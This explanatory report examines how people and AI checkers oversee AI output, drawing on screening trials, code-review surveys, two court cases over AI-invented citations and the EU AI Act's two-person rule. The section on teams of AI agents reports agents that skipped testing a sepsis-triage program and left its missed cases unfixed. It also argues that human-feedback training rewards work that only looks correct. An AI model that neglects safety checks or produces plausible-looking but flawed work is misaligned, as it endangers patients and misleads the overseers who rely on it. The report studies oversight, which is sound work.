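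In all these studies, people could inspect the text, ratings or code before using it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether such findings apply when an AI acts on its own. A reviewer who sees a refund only after the AI has paid it may behave differently from one who must approve it first.

Another problem is that a real AI may miss the same errors that people overlook. The circuit-board experiment largely avoided this because the researchers chose which defects the robot would miss. Students working alone found those five about as easily as the others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that shared blind spots are likely in AI-generated research, because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges. If a fully attentive person could find only 40% of the errors left by a machine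 that catches 94.8%, then 3.1% of all errors would escape instead of 0.8%.

Several AI checkers together catch more errors than one does, but they can all miss the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The remaining seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

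People might be useful for finding omissions. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so they did not share the AI checkers' weakness at finding them. The physicians still missed most omissions and were checking a different kind of text, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is a reason to tell human reviewers which errors the machine tends to miss and have them look for those first.

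### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar to diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not do both, so they had to choose how much to prioritize patients over savings.

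The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two others, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, a program that recommended news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

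In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient records, less likely to discover that it was missing cases, and less likely to try to fix it if they discovered this. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but less of it in the news task.

Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The lead alone often helped, while the specification alone helped less consistently. The specification seems to have made agents' decisions more cautious, but it did not lead them to test more.

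This may not apply to people, for several reasons. Agents do not get tired or bored, and they have no careers to protect. They are trained to follow instructions closely, so an agent with one piece of a program may leave the rest alone because nobody told it to look. A sentence in its instructions can change that, but a person could accept the title of safety lead and still lack the time to read anything. The agents also had to choose between two goals, whereas the students with the circuit boards only had to find defects.

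Another experiment suggests that AI and human checkers lose attention in different ways. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that was told how often drafts contained errors checked either every line or none in 96% of its reviews. It switched from none to all at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. The students with the circuit boards kept searching almost everything but noticed less.

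### Which remedies have worked on people

| Remedy | Test on people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the first result | Human pairs | Second checkers kept up their effort when they had other tasks; no clear benefit when they had only one |
| Promising individual feedback | Students monitoring automation | People checked about as much as those working alone |
| Holding people accountable | Airline pilots | No significant effect |
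| Teaching people about automation errors | Students in flight simulations | They followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events |
| Planted test errors | None in the experiments described here | Unknown for people working after AI |
| A named owner | Indirect | People with sole responsibility checked more |

Individual feedback has the best evidence. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people working in pairs who expected feedback on their own performance each found about as many failures as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. An earlier study of 46 participants, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), also found that the prospect of feedback reduced loafing. In both studies people expected the feedback only after the session, so they improved because they knew someone would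 look at their work, not because they learned how to do it better.

Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but these may simply have been the more careful pilots. Pilots may already expect to answer for their mistakes, which would leave them less room to improve than students had.

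Warnings were less effective than feedback. In Skitka's crew experiment, students who had learned about typical automation errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Making verification easier seems more promising. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort.

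None of the human experiments hid a machine's result from the second checker. This could be worth trying in a task like the circuit-board experiment, where the robot's marks saved the students no time. If the students had searched unmarked boards and the software had then combined their finds with the robot's, together they might have missed close to 0.8%. At the bank, the AI's summary saves a reviewer from reading forty pages, so hiding it would take much more of her time, but the bank could hide it for a random sample of files.

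Planted errors are common at airports, where X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into pictures of luggage so that screeners see threats more often. If the bank's AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a reviewer meets an error once in 200 files. If the bank also plants errors in 5% of files, she meets one about every 18 files. The bank can also use planted errors to measure what share of errors each reviewer catches, which it can't learn from activity logs. If a reviewer catches 70%, it takes about 80 planted errors to estimate this to within 10 percentage points. Obvious planted errors would make that estimate too high, since the experts in *EduPanel* noticed large errors nearly twice as often as small ones.

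The evidence for naming an owner comes mainly from studies of AI agents and of people who worked alone. In the chemical plant experiment, people who knew that nobody else was checking examined 112 decisions instead of 85. This doesn't test named ownership directly, because nobody in the experiment was the named owner within a team. An owner may also check carefully while colleagues stop checking, which would leave the team with one good check instead of two weak ones.

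Researchers could compare these remedies by repeating the circuit-board experiment with a current AI. One group would see the AI's marks with no remedy. Each of the other groups would try one remedy: searching before seeing the marks, getting feedback on their own finds, encountering planted misses from the start, or having one named owner for each board. A remedy that restored half of the lost attention would help people find only about half a defect more out of five. Detecting that difference would take about 120 people per group, roughly six times as many as in the original experiment.

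## Checking teams in practice

Radiologists, programmers and lawyers routinely check each other's work, and AI now does part of the work in all three professions. The best evidence comes from cancer screening, where researchers have run a large randomised trial. The evidence on software comes from surveys and some records of what reviewers did, and the evidence on law comes from court orders about firms whose checks failed.

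### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but many countries are short of radiologists. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists viewed only after reading the unmarked image. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination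 without AI. In both groups, only radiologists could decide to call a woman back for more tests.

An interim analysis covered about 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group. The table shows what radiologists found in that group.

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
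| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist's time therefore went to the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231). They also found more cancers with AI (244 compared with 203).

The interim analysis could not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. To find out, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

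| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (338 of 420) | 73.8% (262 of 355) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.41). The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI procedure passed their test, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

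The rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in that group over the next two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later anyway, and some might never have caused harm. If each group had 355 cancers that mattered within those two years, the AI group's 82 misses would mean a detection rate of 77%.

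The trial tested several changes together. It removed the second radiologist for more than nine in ten women and gave the remaining one a risk score and, for the riskier images, marks to look at. Removing the second radiologist without adding anything would probably do harm. Lång's team cites a pooled analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader did.

The comparison group may also have been easier to match than two fully independent readers, because its second radiologist could see the first one's verdict. In laboratory experiments, some second checkers became less careful under this arrangement.

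Lång and colleagues intended the AI's scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to call back healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. They warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. Screening in the trial lasted about 20 months, which may be too short for such overreliance to develop.

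Results from elsewhere also favour AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist working with AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false alarms fell. The Danish figures do not come from a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

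### Why it was safe to drop a reader

MASAI is the strongest evidence that AI can safely replace part of a human checking pair. Several features of cancer screening helped.

Most importantly, missed cancers are eventually found through later diagnoses, and biopsies show whether an alarm was justified. The researchers also set a safety limit in advance. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists in the AI group had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the actual figure was 6.1.

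The task was also narrow, because each reading ended in a decision to call the woman back or clear her, though radiologists could first discuss a difficult case at a meeting. The software's scores separated high-risk from low-risk images very well, so the researchers knew where a second reader was most useful. At least one radiologist still read every image, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

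The bank from the earlier examples could copy the procedure by having software score each disputed payment and sending the riskiest tenth to two reviewers. But a fraudster who receives a refund will not report the mistake later. The bank would know how much reading time it had saved, but it would have to recheck files itself to find out how many errors its reviewers had missed. If 1% of files contained an undetected error, it would need to recheck about 39,000 in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a 20% increase.

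### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers who want to change a shared program usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it goes in. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written mainly by AI. Their paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough*, compares how the same reviewers said they treat code by humans and code by AI.

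| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky parts | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer about the uncertain part | 11.0% | 16.5% (could be chance) |
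| Ask the author, or whoever prompted the AI, to explain difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 64.9% of reviewers trusted AI-written code less than human-written code at first, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written code more. Many reviewers were less reassured by passing tests when AI had written the code. Some said the AI's tests could be superficial or miss the behaviour that mattered, so reviewers might have to check the tests too.

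The survey also suggests that AI-written code leads to fewer conversations between colleagues. Reviewers were less likely to ask for an explanation, perhaps because the person who prompted the AI may not be able to give one. Reviewers who were unsure were far more likely to block the change than to consult another reviewer. Blocking is cautious, but the team learns less from it than from discussing what might be wrong with the change.

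Reviewers wanted a human to take responsibility for AI-written code, and naming an owner was not enough for them. About 13% chose a named maintenance owner as one of the most useful things to have before a review, whether a human or AI had written the code. But the share who chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human-written code to 33.9% for AI-written code. A bank that names one reviewer as the owner of each AI decision should therefore make sure that reviewer can explain it.

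### Who does the extra work

AI can save an author time by leaving the reviewer to find out whether the code works. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the second paper from the survey, reports that 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One respondent found it unfair for AI to save an author ten minutes but take up an hour of the reviewer's time.

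Many reviewers protected their time by setting conditions for starting a review. Two-thirds wanted the code to pass its automatic tests first, and 41.8% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain it. Almost two-thirds were more likely to postpone or skip a pull request with a vague, AI-generated description.

The reviewers described something like conditional cooperation. Of 128 usable answers about the effort behind a change, 57% described giving more time and better feedback to authors who had visibly made an effort, and 45% described treating code with little visible human work as something to audit. Some reviewers had stopped writing comments meant to teach the author. That is reasonable if nobody will learn from the comments, but newcomers who use AI carefully may also miss out on this teaching because of how others used it.

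AI-generated contributions may already be putting newcomers at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 software projects in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the share of accepted changes from one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. The estimate depends on how well the researchers could predict what would have happened without those contributions.

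### What code reviewers actually do

The survey recorded what people said they do, and comparing human-written and AI-written code side by side may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. In the questions about which changes they would accept, AI-written code always came after human-written code. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences in those answers as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

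Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 conversations from real code reviews and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. This fits the survey, though the extra rounds could come from either more careful reviewers or worse code. If the number of pull requests also rose by 30%, a team would do about 45% more rounds in total.

Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. AI agents also did a substantial part of the reviewing, and humans often steered the agents instead of checking the code independently. The survey asked people how they review, so it could easily miss changes that nobody reviewed. Both findings can be true if reviewers are strict with the AI-written code they read but leave much of it unread.

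An experiment also casts doubt on how strict reviewers are. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed changes, and randomly varied whether a label attributed the changes to a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions. Rahman and colleagues report in their summary that developers accepted more faulty changes when the code was complex. Reviewers who say they distrust AI may still approve its mistakes when the code is complex.

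Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required human involvement and 51% required people to disclose their use of AI. Projects that require human involvement still have to find out whether the person involved read the code.

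### Invented cases at two law firms

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. AI can invent decisions that sound real, and in two American lawsuits in 2025, these fake decisions passed through several lawyers before reaching a court.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates jointly represented a woman in a dispute with her insurer. According to an order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), the errors in their brief began with an outline that a lawyer at Ellis George wrote using AI tools. He emailed it to two lawyers at K&L Gates without mentioning AI. One of them drafted the brief. The other, a partner, commented on it but did not check the citations. He later explained that he had worked with the Ellis George lawyer for years and had no doubts about his accuracy.

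Ellis George took charge of finalising and filing the brief. The K&L Gates partner "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include checking the citations. Apparently nobody at either firm checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. A colleague who looked up five citations at random would have had an 89% chance of finding a wrong one.

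Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over documents, found the brief persuasive, so he looked up the decisions it cited to learn more. He could not find two of them and emailed the lawyers. Later that day they sent a new version without those two citations, but with about half a dozen other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner said he had assumed that the problem was limited to the two citations and came from technical trouble with the filing. Wilner thought this second failure was perhaps the worst part, because he had warned the lawyers and given them a chance to correct the brief.

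K&L Gates restricted access to specialised legal AI tools, and neither of the two K&L Gates lawyers involved could use them. The restriction did not protect the firm from AI-generated material in another firm's outline. An oversight team has the same problem if it controls which tools its members use but never asks how a colleague in another department produced a document.

*Johnson v. Dunn*, a case about an Alabama prisoner, involved lawyers at a single firm, Butler Snow. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), one lawyer drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. A supervising partner asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without checking them. The drafter then corrected grammar and typing errors, signed the motions and filed them. He told the court that he did not normally check citations his supervisors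 had added.

The partners and junior lawyers may each have thought checking was somebody else's job. The supervisor could expect the person who signed a motion to check it, while the drafter relied on the supervisor's work. Relying on each other this way may have done little harm when supervisors took cases from a legal database, where a citation might be badly chosen but the case would exist. Johnson's lawyers, who had a strong reason to look for faults in the motions and no reason to protect the people who wrote them, eventually noticed the problem.

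### Who paid for the mistakes

| Person or firm | Part in the false citations | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacey v. State Farm** | | |
| Ellis George lawyer | Used AI and did not tell his colleagues | None |
| K&L Gates lawyers | Used or reviewed the outline without checking its citations | None |
| Both firms | Filed the brief, then a corrected version that was still wrong | Joint payment of $31,100 |
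| **Johnson v. Dunn** | | |
| Supervising partner | Added ChatGPT's citations without checking | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| Drafting lawyer | Signed and filed both motions without checking | The same |
| Head of the practice group | Named on both motions | The same |
| Two other lawyers | Each named on one motion | None |
| Butler Snow | Employed all five | None |

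Wilner called the *Lacey* errors a "collective debacle". He spared the individual lawyers because they had admitted their mistakes fully and apologised sincerely. He also refused to consider their briefs and denied the document request that the briefs supported, reasoning that the prospect of losing would deter other lawyers. That part of the penalty fell on the client, who was not at fault.

Judge Anna Manasco, who decided *Johnson*, thought fines and reprimands had failed to deter lawyers from filing invented cases. She saw Butler Snow's repeated warnings to its staff about AI as a further reason for a tougher penalty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). The partner who had used ChatGPT asked her not to punish his colleagues for his error, but she gave the drafter, who had not known ChatGPT was used, the same sanctions as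 the partner.

Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* reports that the head of the practice group reviewed one of the motions after the partner added the citations, but did not check the citations. The judge released two lawyers. One said he had played no part in drafting or filing, and the drafter had put the other's name on a motion by mistake.

In the blame experiments described earlier, people assigned an AI about a third of the responsibility for an error, but both courts held only humans and their firms responsible. The lawyers were not in a moral crumple zone, because they had full control and could have looked up the cases.

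The two penalties give a team different reasons to check. If firms pay together, each lawyer may still leave the checking to a colleague. Penalizing everyone who signs or reviews a document makes that riskier, but it also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. Wilner rewarded lawyers with leniency for admitting their mistakes, although they did so only after he had demanded an explanation. Two cases are too few to show which approach works better. They also don't show how often lawyers catch invented citations before filing, because those never reach a judge.

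### Two people for one identification

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph requires two people rather than one for remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people, usually from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database.

Under that rule, an organisation may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppose the law allowed the bank to use such cameras, and they matched a visitor to a photograph of a known fraudster. Two people would have to confirm the match before staff could turn the visitor away.

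The rule does not cover systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan to unlock an account. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those exceptions matter because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

Under the Act, the rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postpones that date to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the rule works.

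A document signed by several people may not have been checked by any of them. Each motion in *Johnson v. Dunn* carried the names of four lawyers, none of whom had looked up the false citations. Under American court rules, a lawyer who presents a document to a court already promises that they have made a reasonable inquiry, and the drafter told the judge he understood what his signature meant.

Two attentive people who each miss 20% of false matches would together let only 4% through. If the second person approved, without looking, three-quarters of the matches the first had approved, 16% would get through.

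The word "separately" suggests that the law requires two real checks, but the article does not require the second person to decide without seeing the first person's answer. According to the Act's introductory text, it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. Such a log would show who confirmed a match and when, but not whether the second person had compared the faces or trusted the first person's answer.
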